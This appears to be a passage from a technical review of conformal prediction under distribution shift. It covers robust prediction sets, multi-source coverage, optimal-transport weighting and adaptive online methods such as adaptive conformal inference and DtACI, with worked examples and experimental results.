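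The Lévy–Prokhorov and chi-squared sets both kept valid coverage. Their sizes were similar on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were considerably smaller on MNIST. The Lévy–Prokhorov method also had a practical advantage, because k = 2 worked for every combination of noise and label errors, whereas the chi-squared radius needed tuning for each. However, k = 2 was not a proven limit on how fast the score can change, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the coverage seen in the experiments.

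A third test used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The calibration images came from camera positions in the training data, and the test images came from new positions with different backgrounds, light and mixes of animals. Aolaritei and colleagues varied ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02. For the parameter pairs that gave 90% coverage, the prediction sets contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes. The researchers identified these pairs using labelled test images, which a user at a new camera position would not have. They left automatic estimation of the parameters to future work.

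### Coverage for several known sources

An organisation with labelled data from several hospitals can seek prediction sets that are valid at each of them, without knowing which one a new patient comes from, so it may not need to measure a distance between distributions. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, build a conformal set from each source's calibration data and return the union.

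If the new case comes from source 3, the set for source 3 contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α, so the union does too. The same is true of every other source, and therefore of any mixture of them. The guarantee does not extend to a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those at all the others.

If every source uses the same score, the union is the set with the highest threshold. In the earlier example of forecasts that are less accurate on hot days, treating hot days and other days as two sources gives a half-width of 2.47. Cauchois and colleagues' search over slabs gives the same half-width, but labelled sources make the search unnecessary.

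Using a different score for each source can make the union larger than necessary. Suppose that for some input the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1, centred on 20 in one source and on 22 in the other. The union of the two 90% intervals runs from 18.36 to 23.64 and contains 95% of outcomes under either source. The interval from 18.72 to 23.28 contains 90% under either source and is 14% shorter.

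Yang and Jin derive the general form of the smallest such set. For an input x, it contains the outcomes y with

λ₁(x) f₁(y | x) + … + λ_K(x) f_K(y | x) > 1,

apart from possible ties at exactly 1. Here K is the number of sources, f_k is the density of the outcome in source k, and λ_k(x) is a weight that is positive only if coverage in source k is exactly 1 − α at that input. Sources that are already covered with room to spare get no weight. The method estimates the densities and weights from training data and uses the negative of this sum as a common score, which it calibrates separately on each source. Bad estimates make the sets larger but don't affect the guarantee.

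In simulations with three sources and 2000 labelled cases from each, these sets had close to 90% coverage under the worst source. They were 34% smaller than the plain union in classification and about 22% narrower in regression when outcomes depended linearly on the inputs. Yang and Jin also predicted a wealth index from satellite images, with urban and rural areas as sources. Sets calibrated on only one source had coverage as low as about 60%, while the new sets stayed near 90% in both.

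### An f-divergence ball around every mixture

Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, allow the test distribution to lie outside the mixtures of the sources, as long as it is within f-divergence ρ of at least one mixture. At ρ = 0, they cover the same distributions as Yang and Jin.

For each possible threshold, they compute the share of scores below it in each source and take the lowest. They then choose the smallest threshold at which this lowest share reaches the adjusted level. This is the same as computing the robust threshold of Cauchois and colleagues for each source and using the highest. The threshold works for any mixture of the sources because the share of scores below it is then an average of the sources' shares, which all reach the adjusted level.

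One ball around the pooled sources would be simpler, but it might not contain the sources themselves. Zou and Liu calculate that a source that makes up a share λ of the pool has a KL divergence from it of log(1/λ) if the sources don't overlap, and at most that if they do. For ten hospitals of equal size whose data don't overlap, the radius would have to be log 10, or about 2.3, and the threshold would have to be so high that only about one calibration score in 260 billion exceeds it. With a ball around every mixture of the sources, a radius of ρ = 0 is enough to cover all ten.

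Their finite-sample correction is large. With two sources, 1000 calibration scores from each and ρ = 0, it raises the level from 90% to about 96%. They argue that the earlier proof fails because examples from different sources are not exchangeable. But a source's calibration scores are still exchangeable with a new score from the same source, so the rank argument works for each source separately. If β is the adjusted level and source i has mᵢ calibration scores, it is enough to take the score of rank ⌈β(mᵢ + 1)⌉ in each source and use the highest of these scores. Averaging over the sources and applying Jensen's inequality as before then gives coverage of at least 1 − α. In the example, this means taking the 901st smallest score in each source instead of roughly the 962nd.

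Zou and Liu tested the method only on simulated data, where the coverage of ordinary sets fell below the target and the coverage of theirs stayed above it. They say they did not know how to set ρ for real data sets. Having several sources reduces the shift that ρ must account for, but doesn't show how much remains.

### A transport bound without new labels

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses data from after the shift, but only unlabelled inputs. It bounds the total coverage gap, which is the difference between coverage before and after the shift, averaged over all coverage levels from 0 to 100%. If F and G are the distribution functions of the calibration scores and the new scores, the gap is at most the average of |F(s) − G(s)| over calibration scores s. That average is at most the highest density of the calibration scores times the 1-Wasserstein distance,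 which is the average distance the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Without labels G is unknown, but in classification the scores of all the possible labels limit it. Taking the lowest score for every image gives a distribution function U that is never below G, and taking the highest gives a function L that is never above it. Since G(s) lies between L(s) and U(s), its distance from F(s) is at most

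½(|F(s) − L(s)| + |F(s) − U(s)| + U(s) − L(s)).

Averaging this over the calibration scores gives a bound computable without labels. The bound can be very loose. Where F lies between L and U, it equals U − L, which is large whenever the possible labels have very different scores, even if the distribution hasn't shifted.

Even a small total gap would not guarantee coverage close to the target at the level the user cares about. With plenty of calibration data, a gap of 10 percentage points at one level forces smaller gaps at neighbouring levels, but the total gap can still be as small as 0.005, an average of half a percentage point over all levels. Sets with a 95% target can therefore have 85% coverage even when the total gap is this small. Separate bounds for a single level exist, but according to the paper they are less effective for its main purpose, choosing weights for the calibration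 examples.

The algorithm adjusts the weights to minimize the bound, then takes the weighted quantile as the threshold. A second version replaces the lowest score with the score of a label drawn from the model's probabilities, and the highest with the score of a label drawn uniformly at random. In the experiments, the distributions of these two scores usually enclosed the true score distribution, but this is not guaranteed.

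The experiments used iWildCam and ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. With 300 labelled old examples, 300 unlabelled new ones and a 90% target, the average coverage and number of labels per set were:

| Calibration | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 79.6%, 24 | 78.7%, 3 | 29.8%, 3 |
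| Estimated density ratio | 80.3%, 26 | 84.0%, 5 | 48.2%, 29 |
| Transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2%, 38 | 92.7%, 18 | 74.7%, 151 |
| Transport, sampled labels | 88.2%, 46 | 94.8%, 29 | 84.0%, 266 |
| Labels from the new distribution | 90.0%, 52 | 89.8%, 11 | 89.7%, 339 |

The transport weights recovered much of the lost coverage where density ratios recovered little. They also overshot the target under mild corruption and fell short of it under severe corruption, so they don't replace a guarantee at a chosen coverage level. When there is little or no shift, they can make coverage worse, so the paper advises checking for a shift first. As the last row shows, this model's prediction sets need about a third of ImageNet's 1000 labels to reach 90% coverage on severely corrupted images, even with labelled data from the new distribution, and no reweighting can fix that.

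The 52 labels on iWildCam contrast with the 7 that Aolaritei and colleagues report. Both papers rank labels by the model's estimated probability, so the difference presumably comes from the models and test samples rather than from how each paper handles the shift.

### Adversarial changes to each input

In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input slightly to mislead the model, for instance by changing an image's pixels in a way people can't see. The usual assumption is that the attacker can change each input by at most ε and that the unaltered inputs still come from the calibration distribution. An f-divergence ball instead limits the change to the distribution as a whole, with no separate limit on each input.

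If no allowed change raises a score by more than c, adding c to the threshold produces a set that contains the outcome whenever the ordinary set would have contained it without the attack. Distributional guarantees ensure only that the overall coverage rate stays high, so a method with such a guarantee may miss outcomes that it would have covered before the shift.

The attacks produce distributions inside a W∞ ball, so a W∞ guarantee covers them if ε is measured in the same way. But c can be large, because attackers look for the directions in which the score rises fastest, and in image classifiers a tiny change can raise it a great deal. According to Aolaritei and colleagues, Gendler and colleagues use a score based on randomised smoothing, which averages over random noise added to the input so that no small change has a large effect. Aolaritei and colleagues add that adversarial methods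 tend to give overly conservative sets.

Adversarial guarantees do not protect against a change in the mix of cases. A hospital that starts to admit older patients may see many more high scores even though no one has altered an image. Zou and Liu also point out that adversarial guarantees do not cover changes larger than ε, just as their own guarantees do not cover shifts beyond ρ.

### When each approach stops being informative

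The approaches differ in which changes they allow and what the user has to supply. All of them return every outcome when there are too few calibration examples for the required level.

| Approach | Changes it allows | What the user must know | When every outcome enters the set, even with unlimited calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-squared ball | Old cases become more or less common | ρ | Never, for a finite ρ and scores without an upper limit |
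| Total variation ball | A share ρ of cases moves anywhere | ρ | ρ > α |
| W∞ ball | Every case moves by up to ε | ε and its effect on the score | The raised threshold reaches the highest possible score |
| Lévy–Prokhorov ball | Both of the above | ε, its effect on the score, and ρ | Either of the above |
| Union over sources | Any mixture of the sources | Labelled data from each source | The sources' sets together contain every outcome |
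| f-divergence ball around mixtures | Any mixture, then a shift of size ρ | Labelled data from each source, and ρ | As for the chosen f-divergence |

In classification, a score of 1 minus the estimated probability can't exceed 1, so a local shift of 0.07 in the scores raises an ordinary threshold of 0.93 to the maximum and the prediction set includes every label. The negative logarithm of the probability has no upper limit, but a shift of 0.07 in that score means something different, because it multiplies probabilities by a constant factor instead of subtracting from them. For an f-divergence ball, the two scores give the same sets because they put the labels in the same order, but with a transport ball, the user must choose the score and ε together.

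## Adjusting the prediction set after every outcome

If outcomes keep arriving after the distribution has changed, the user can correct the threshold as she goes instead of fixing it in advance.

With exchangeable data, adding each new outcome to the calibration data and recomputing the quantile is enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that if full conformal prediction is updated this way and no scores are tied, misses at different steps are independent and long-run coverage converges to 1 − α. Under drift, past scores no longer represent current ones, so Gibbs and Candès also adjust the quantile level, a method they call adaptive conformal inference.

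### The update rule

The target error rate α stays fixed. Alongside it, the method keeps a working error rate α_t, which usually starts at α. Each step t goes as follows:

1. The input X_t arrives.
2. The method takes the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores as its threshold and returns every outcome whose score does not exceed it.
3. The true outcome arrives. The miss indicator err_t is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if the set contained it.
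4. The working error rate becomes α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t), where γ > 0 is the step size.

Between steps, the user may refit the model, change the score function or replace the calibration data.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A lower working error rate gives a higher quantile and a larger set. One miss cancels nine hits, so the working error rate holds steady only if one set in ten misses.

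In the forecasting example, the calibration errors are normal with standard deviation 1. Five days might go like this:

| Day | Working error rate | Half-width | Size of the forecast error | Result | Next working error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1.645 | 0.40 | hit | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 1.642 | 1.90 | miss | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 1.665 | 2.30 | miss | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 1.688 | 0.80 | hit | 0.0920 |
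| 5 | 0.0920 | 1.685 | 1.67 | hit | 0.0925 |

On day 5, the interval contains an error that the original half-width of 1.645 would have missed. The final rate depends only on the number of misses, not their order. Two misses in five days give a rate of 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.5 − 2) = 0.0925.

These corrections are small, so adjusting to a large shift takes time. Suppose the standard deviation doubles overnight and the calibration scores stay the same. The correct half-width is then 3.29, which requires a working error rate of 0.001. Without chance fluctuations, the working error rate would take about 86 days to fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and by then coverage would have risen only from 59% to 80%.

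The rate also does not settle at 0.001, because the next miss lowers it to −0.0035. The interval is infinite when the rate is zero or below, so it stays infinite for eight days, until enough hits raise the rate above zero. Replacing old calibration scores with recent ones avoids this problem, because the working error rate that gives 90% coverage returns to 0.1 as scores from after the change fill the calibration set.

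Gibbs and Candès also tried replacing err_t with a weighted average of all past misses, in which each outcome counts 5% less than the one after it. The working error rate followed a smoother but otherwise very similar path, so they kept the simpler rule.

### Why long-run coverage reaches the target

The proof requires defining the set as all possible outcomes when the working error rate is below 0 and as empty when the rate is above 1.

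The working error rate α_t then always lies between −γ and 1 + γ. A miss lowers it by γ(1 − α), which is less than γ, so a step from 0 or above can't take it below −γ. Once it is below 0, the set can't miss, so the next step raises it. Similarly, a step from 1 or below raises it by less than γ, and once it is above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next step lowers it.

Adding up all the updates from step 1 to step T gives

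α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

Rearranged, this says that

(share of misses up to step T) − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since both working error rates on the right lie in a bounded range, the numerator can't grow with T. The difference between the share of misses and α is therefore at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

which shrinks to zero as T grows.

The argument makes no assumptions about the data, so it holds for trends, crashes and seasonal patterns, and even if an opponent sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome. It also holds for any model and any score, however bad, because it depends only on the number of misses.

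The coverage guarantee depends on allowing the full and empty sets. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states that the user must not clip the working error rate. Suppose a forecaster avoids infinite intervals by never letting the rate fall below 0.01. If the standard deviation doubles and the calibration scores stay the same, coverage can't exceed about 80% for as long as the change lasts. Coverage also falls short if a user replaces every infinite threshold with the largest score seen so far and new scores keep exceeding it.

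### How tight the bound is

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1000 steps, the share of misses can differ from 10% by up to 18 percentage points, so coverage could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. After 10,000 steps, the difference is at most 1.8 percentage points.

But nearly all of this slack is for coverage above the target. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, treats the two sides separately and shows that misses exceed αT by at most α/γ + 1 − α, which is 20.9 for the same settings. Coverage is therefore at least 87.9% after 1000 steps and 89.8% after 10,000. The largest excess in Liu's experiments with these settings was 12 misses. In the other direction, the method can have 1800 hits in a row before the working error rate climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the sets become empty.

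The method needs the excess misses to reach the new level. To lower the working error rate from 0.1 to 0.001 with γ = 0.005, it must make 19.8 more misses than a tenth of the number of steps, however many steps it takes. Gibbs and Candès use a similar calculation to argue that the bound can't be much better without assumptions about the starting value. In a simplified model with one fixed target rate and no random noise, the gap in average coverage scales as the distance from the starting rate to the target, divided by γT.

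With a larger step size of γ = 0.05, the same adjustment takes about two excess misses instead of twenty. However, three misses in a row would then be enough to take the rate from 0.1 to below zero, compared with 12 at γ = 0.01 and 23 at γ = 0.005.

*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) found in simulations that a step size of γ = 0.05 produced infinite intervals orders of magnitude more often than γ = 0.01. In one setting, the larger step gave 562 infinite intervals. The smaller step gave a finite interval that missed the outcome in only 53 of those cases, so most of the infinite intervals were unnecessary. An infinite interval still counts as covering the outcome in the coverage bound.

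### Moving the threshold directly

A simpler version of the method skips the calibration quantile and moves the threshold q_t itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

Here the step size η has the same units as the score. With η = 0.1 degrees and a 90% coverage target, a miss increases the temperature forecast's half-width by 0.09 degrees and a hit reduces it by 0.01 degrees. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) call this rule quantile tracking in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*.

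The rule comes from a standard way of estimating quantiles, which is to minimise the pinball loss. For a threshold q and a score s, this loss is

- (1 − α)(s − q) if s is above q
- α(q − s) if s is at or below q

At a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 for each degree the threshold falls below the score and 0.1 for each degree it exceeds the score. A half-width of 1.645 degrees therefore gives a loss of about 0.23 if the forecast error is 1.9 degrees, and about 0.12 if the error is 0.4 degrees.

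As q increases, the average loss changes at the rate α − P(s > q). This rate is zero when scores exceed the threshold with probability α, so the 1 − α quantile minimises the average loss. For a single score, the slope of the loss is α − 1 after a miss and α after a hit, or α − err_t in both cases. Gradient descent subtracts η times the slope from q, which gives the rule above. The method is more precisely called subgradient descent, because the loss has a kink at q = s, where the slope is not unique. It is online because each step uses only the latest score.

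The original method is also subgradient descent on a pinball loss, but it works with error rates instead of scores. For each outcome, let β_t be the largest working error rate at which the set would still have contained it. On day 2 of the example, the forecast error of 1.9 gives β = 0.057. The working error rate was larger, at 0.1005, so the set did not contain the outcome. Replacing the score by 1 − β_t and the threshold by 1 − α_t turns the score-based rule into the original method.

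The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) credits Gibbs and Candès with the idea of setting the threshold by online gradient descent. But *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) points out that they did not apply the descent step to the interval's width. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) also note in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that the original procedure updates the level.

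The coverage proof for quantile tracking requires bounded scores. If all scores lie between 0 and B, a threshold of B or more can't miss and a threshold below 0 always misses, so the threshold stays within η of the range from 0 to B. Summing the updates as before shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). If the forecast is never wrong by more than 10 degrees, a step of 0.1 degrees gives a bound of 101/T, or about 0.01 after 10,000 days. The user needs to know B to calculate the bound, but not to run the method.

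Quantile tracking handles the doubled standard deviation better. The half-width has to grow by 1.645 degrees, which takes about 16 excess misses, and a miss at the correct half-width of 3.29 raises it only to 3.38 instead of making the interval infinite. However, a suitable η depends on the scale of the scores, while a suitable γ does not. A step of 0.1 degrees Celsius is 0.18 degrees Fahrenheit, and no single η suits both a calm market and a crash.

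The rule can also fail when scores are unbounded. If forecast errors grew by one degree every day, the threshold could rise by at most 0.09 degrees a day, so the intervals would eventually miss every outcome. Adaptive conformal inference would still reach 90% coverage on such data, but only by returning infinite intervals on nine days out of ten.

Standard results in online learning theory bound the regret of this kind of descent. Regret here is the total pinball loss minus the smallest total that any fixed level could have achieved. Gibbs and Candès mention the connection only briefly, because a fixed level is the wrong benchmark when the best level keeps changing.

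### Tracking a slowly changing environment

Long-run coverage leaves open how close coverage is to the target at any one step. Gibbs and Candès study this question in a simplified model of drift, a hidden Markov model, with these assumptions:

- The environment has a state A_t that the user can't see. The next state depends on the past only through the current one.
- Given the states, the examples are independent, and each comes from the distribution that belongs to its state.
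- The model, the score function and the calibration quantiles never change.
- The working error rate and the state together have a unique stationary distribution, and the method has already run long enough to reach it.

Let M(p|a) be the probability of a miss in state a when the working error rate is p. For each state, some rate α*_a gives exactly the target, so that M(α*_a|a) = α. Finally, assume that changing p by some amount changes the miss probability by at most L times as much. Theorem 4.2 then states that

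E[(M(α_t|A_t) − α)²] ≤ L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2,

where D is the average size of the change in the required rate α*_a from one step to the next.

The part with D/γ comes from lag. The faster the required rate moves and the smaller the step size, the further the method falls behind. The part Lγ/2 comes from noise, because every hit or miss moves the working error rate even if it was already right. Increasing γ reduces the lag but adds noise. The bound is smallest at

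γ = √(2D).

The proof tracks the squared distance between the working error rate and the required one. On average, the update moves the working rate toward the required rate, which reduces the squared distance by at least 2γ/L times the squared error in the miss probability. The random part of the update adds at most γ² to the squared distance, and the movement of the required rate adds at most 2(1 + γ)D on average. In the stationary distribution the average squared distance doesn't change, so the average reduction must equal the average increase. Dividing by 2γ/L gives the theorem.

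In the ideal case, when the calibration quantiles are correct in every state, L is 1. If the required rate then moves by 0.0001 per step on average, the best step size is about 0.014. The bound on the squared error is also 0.014, which corresponds to a typical coverage error of up to 12 percentage points. A step size of γ = 0.005 is optimal for a much slower drift of 0.0125 over 1000 steps.

These figures overstate the error. If nothing changes, the bound at γ = 0.005 allows a typical error of 5 percentage points, while a direct calculation gives about 1.5. The bound is larger because the proof replaces the squared random step with γ², although the squared step averages only α(1 − α)γ², which is 11 times smaller at a 90% target. In the lag term, the proof also bounds the working error rate by 1 + γ, when the rate is usually close to 0.1. The formula for γ therefore shows how the best step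 size grows with the drift, but not which value to use. It also requires knowing D, which automatic methods for choosing γ do not.

Even the 1.5 points are a real drawback. Gui and colleagues stress that a method with constant steps never settles, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even if the data are independent draws from one distribution.

The constant L can matter more than the step size. In the forecasting example with a doubled standard deviation, lowering the working error rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises coverage from 80% to 90%, so the miss probability changes 11 times as much as the rate. This ratio grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so no finite L exists for this shift and the theorem doesn't apply. The calibration scores contain almost no errors as large as the ones that now determine coverage, so the required rate is tiny and hard to hit.

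Theorem 4.1, which assumes the same model, concerns the average share of misses over T steps. The sets grow after a run of misses, which makes further misses less likely, so this feedback can't make the average more variable than it would be with independent draws. Long stretches in one state can increase the variability, because the sets may be slightly too small throughout a stretch. At γ = 0.005 and 10,000 steps, the theorem gives a weaker bound than the assumption-free 0.018, but unlike that bound, it doesn't get worse as the drift and the best step size shrink.

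Gibbs and Candès do not expect these assumptions to hold exactly anywhere. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they call three of them major: the size of the shift is known, the data follow a hidden Markov model, and the user never refits the regression model. Their own experiments had already violated the third. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the theorem to outcomes that arrive several steps late, with D measuring the movement over the whole delay.

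### Stock volatility

In their main 2021 experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted the squared daily return of a stock, a measure of its volatility. They used a GARCH(1,1) model, which computes each day's expected squared return from a constant, the previous day's squared return and the previous day's forecast. They refitted the model every day to the last 1250 trading days, or about five years. The score was the absolute forecast error divided by the forecast, and they calibrated on the last 1250 scores. They aimed for 90% coverage and chose γ = 0.005 because it kept the working error rate fairly stable but still let it adapt.

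The comparison method used the same forecasts and rolling calibration data but always took the 90% quantile, so any difference between the two methods comes from updating the working error rate rather than from fresher data. For each day, the researchers plotted coverage over the surrounding 500 days.

The experiments covered 12 stocks and indices. The main text shows four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so these graphs can't be used to estimate how often a fixed level fails. The appendix shows the other eight. On all 12, the adaptive method's local coverage stayed close to 90%. On the four main stocks, it varied no more than it would if misses were independent with a 10% chance each day, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points over 500 days. The fixed method's coverage strayed far from 90% for long periods, as with Fannie Mae in 2008.

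The coverage proof explains much of this stability. Over any 500 days, the number of misses minus 50 equals the fall in the working error rate divided by 0.005. If the rate starts the window at 0.1, misses can exceed 50 by at most 20.9, so coverage in that window is at least 85.8% whatever the market does. The graphs show coverage and the working error rate but not interval widths, so readers can't tell from them how informative the sets remained during the crisis.

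When Gibbs and Candès used the plain absolute error as the score, without dividing by the forecast, local coverage swung much more widely around 90%, even with the adaptive update. If expected volatility rises 16-fold and the GARCH model is right, forecast errors also become 16 times as large, and so does the plain score. Dividing the error by the forecast cancels this increase.

The update rule suggests how this happens. In a calm period, errors are small compared with the past five years, so hits accumulate and the working error rate climbs. If it has reached 0.3 when turbulence returns, the method starts with sets that are far too small and can make up to 60.9 excess misses before the sets become infinite. Over 500 days, that would lower coverage to about 78%. Gibbs and Candès say that a larger step size partly solves the problem. But if the score's distribution stays stable, the update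 has less to correct, and D is smaller in the hidden Markov model.

### Election night

The other experiment imitates a forecast that *The Washington Post* published during the 2020 American presidential election. As counties finished counting, the newspaper used conformal prediction to give ranges for the vote totals in the remaining counties. These ranges would be valid if counties reported in random order, but eastern counties report before western ones and small rural counties before large urban ones.

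Gibbs and Candès predicted the number of votes for Joe Biden in each of about 3000 counties. They predicted the change from the previous Democratic vote using each county's ethnic, age and sex composition, median income and level of education. A regression model estimated the 5% and 95% quantiles of this change, and the score measured how far the actual change lay outside that range. Predictions began after 500 counties. For each new county, they randomly chose three quarters of all earlier counties to fit the model and used the rest for calibration.

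One experiment created drift by ordering counties by time zone, from east to west, and shuffling them within each zone. With a fixed level, coverage measured over windows of 300 counties fell sharply whenever the time zone changed. With the adaptive update, coverage stayed near 90%, with deviations similar to those of independent draws.

This drift is a series of abrupt changes, each followed by a stable period, unlike the gradual movement in the hidden Markov model. The test reproduces the east–west order but not the tendency of urban counties to report late. The test also provides each county's result before the next prediction, while on a real election night many counties count at the same time and their results arrive late or in batches. Gibbs and Candès list delayed and batched outcomes among the open problems and note that their experiments cover only two domains.

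## Setting the speed of adjustment

The best step size is γ = √(2D), where D is the speed at which the required level moves, but a forecaster doesn't know D in advance. The sets lag behind the drift if the step is too small and fluctuate needlessly if it is too large.

### What a wrong step size costs

Suppose the standard deviation of the forecast errors rises steadily from 1 to 2 over 10,000 days. The half-width that gives 90% coverage then rises from 1.645 to 3.29, or by about 0.000165 a day. Quantile tracking raises its threshold only by missing more often than the target allows. With step size η, keeping up with this drift takes an excess miss rate of about 0.000165/η. Near the end of the period, the update rule gives approximately these results:

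| Step size η | Average coverage | Average half-width | Standard deviation of coverage from day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 78.5% | 2.48 | 0.4 points |
| 0.01 | 88.4% | 3.15 | 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 89.8% | 3.29 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 90.0% | 3.5 | 7 points |

With the smallest step, the threshold has risen only half as far as it needs to after 10,000 days. With the largest step, a single miss widens the interval by 0.9 degrees on each side. Coverage is then right on average, but about seven percentage points off on a typical day. The intervals are also about 6% too wide on average, because widening an interval by a given amount adds less coverage than narrowing it by the same amount removes.

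The best step for this drift is about 0.02, which keeps the typical coverage error near 1.3 points. If the same rise took 1000 days instead of 10,000, the best step would be about 0.1.

Any positive step has a cost when the data are exchangeable. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* calculates it for the method that updates the level, assuming that the calibration quantiles are exact. For small γ, the average interval length grows by

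½ γα(1 − α) Q″(1 − α),

where Q is the quantile function of the scores and Q″ its second derivative. For normal errors and a 90% target, the formula gives intervals 1.6% longer at γ = 0.03 and 2.6% longer at γ = 0.05. The paper prints 1.59% and 3.38% and attributes both to a 99% target, but for that target its formula gives about 9% and 15%.

Correlated errors can justify a positive step size even without drift. In one simulated series from the same paper, each forecast error was 0.99 times the previous one plus a little noise. With a rolling calibration set and a fixed 90% level, coverage over 500 time steps was 72.6%, because the intervals missed long runs of outcomes. Coverage was 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05.

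In further simulations, the step size that gave the shortest average intervals first rose and then fell as the correlation between errors increased. Strongly correlated errors stay large or small for a long time, so the method has time to adapt even with a small step, and a small step produces fewer infinite intervals.

### Running several step sizes at once

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès run the update at several step sizes in parallel and weight them by recent performance. They call the method dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference, or DtACI. At each step it does the following:

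1. Average the working error rates of all the candidates, using their current weights, and build the prediction set at this average rate.
2. When the outcome arrives, find β, the largest working error rate at which the set would still have contained it.
3. Compute each candidate's pinball loss. For a candidate with rate a, this is (1 − α)(a − β) if its own set would have missed the outcome and α(β − a) otherwise.
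4. Multiply each candidate's weight by exp(−κ × loss), where κ controls how quickly the weights respond.
5. Take a small share of the total weight and divide it equally among the candidates.
6. Update each candidate's rate with its own step size and its own hit or miss.

The experiments used eight step sizes, doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. The user must still choose κ and the redistributed share, but Gibbs and Candès derive both from the number of consecutive steps over which the method should perform well. For 500 steps and a 90% target, κ is about 2.8 and the share is one thousandth.

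Suppose an outcome has β = 0.057, as on the second day of the earlier five-day example. A candidate with a rate of 0.10 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.043, or 0.039, and its weight shrinks by about 10%. A candidate with a rate of 0.05 has a loss of 0.0007, and its weight hardly changes. Several misses in a row therefore move weight towards the candidates that react faster.

The redistribution keeps every candidate's weight at or above 1/8000 of the total, so a large step size that performed badly while the drift was slow can regain influence when the drift speeds up. To catch up with a candidate that holds nearly all the weight, a candidate at that minimum must accumulate about 3.3 less loss from then on.

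### Regret over a local stretch of time

For a stretch of n steps, let α*_t be the working error rate that would give exactly the target coverage at step t. Let V be the total movement of this rate, the sum of |α*_t − α*_{t−1}| over the stretch. The local regret is the method's average pinball loss minus the average loss of the sequence α*_t. This sequence changes with the environment, whereas the ordinary regret of gradient descent compares the method with a single fixed rate.

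With κ and the redistributed share tuned for n, the expected local regret of DtACI is at most

2R√((log(kn) + 2)/n) + 4(1 + γₘₐₓ)²√((V + 1)/n),

where k is the number of candidates, γₘₐₓ the largest step size and R the root mean square of the method's loss. The bound holds for every stretch of that length and any data.

The first term is the regret added by not knowing which candidate is best. The second comes from a bound on the regret of a single candidate. That bound has one part for lag, proportional to (V + 1)/γ, and another for noise, proportional to γn. The two parts balance when γ is near √((V + 1)/n). Since each candidate step size is twice the previous one, some candidate is within a factor of two of this value. The theorem formally requires the largest step size to be just above 1, but for n = 500 the proof also works with a largest step size of 0.128 if V is below about 7.

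The bound shows how the error grows with √(V/n), but at practical lengths it is too loose to tell us almost anything about the loss itself. With the experimental settings, n = 500 and a constant required rate, the bound is about 0.24. Here the correct 90% level has an average loss of 0.045, while always returning every outcome has a loss of 0.05. To rule out that useless method, the bound would have to fall below the difference of 0.005, which would take more than a million steps.

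A low pinball loss also implies a working error rate close to the required one if the density of β is at least some p > 0 everywhere between 0 and 1. The excess loss is then at least p/2 times the squared difference between the two rates. The density condition can fail when forecasts improve, because new errors then almost never reach the tail of the old calibration scores.

The theory for DtACI needs none of the three major assumptions behind the 2021 result on drift, but its long-run coverage guarantee is weaker than the one for a single step size. With a single step size, long-run coverage converges to the target on any data, because every miss raises the next threshold. In DtACI, each candidate reacts to its own misses, and the user sees a set based on the candidates' weighted average. Gibbs and Candès's proof of exact long-run coverage requires κ and the redistributed share to shrink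 to zero, which would make the method slower to react. They recommend constant values and report that the resulting bias was too small to matter in any of their examples.

### Volatility and COVID-19 cases

Gibbs and Candès first compared DtACI with two alternatives in simulations where they knew the true coverage. One was AgACI, the method from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* for combining step sizes. The other was multivalid conformal prediction (MVP), which chooses from a grid of thresholds according to their past coverage.

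In one simulation the mean of the outcome jumped back and forth between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, and finally between the small values again. The required working error rate therefore alternated between about 0.09 and 0.11 in the first and last phases, but between 0.003 and 0.59 in the middle one. DtACI raised its average step size when the large jumps began and lowered it when they ended. AgACI raised its step size late and never lowered it, so its coverage errors stayed large in the last phase. MVP didn't adapt. When the mean was constant, AgACI and MVP did slightly better than DtACI, whose step size can't reach zero.

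The stock market experiment used the same volatility model as in 2021 on Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae. DtACI kept coverage over moving 500-day windows near 90% for all four stocks, whether the score was the absolute error or the error divided by the forecast. The single step size used in 2021 had worked much less well with the absolute error. DtACI's deviations from 90% had almost the same distribution as if each day's prediction set had missed independently with probability 10%. AgACI was nearly as good, except for a short period around the 2009 crisis when it reacted slowly to the rise in Fannie Mae's volatility.

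Local coverage could be correct even if the sets alternated between too small and too large. When the days were grouped by working error rate to check for this, coverage was close to 90% in most groups.

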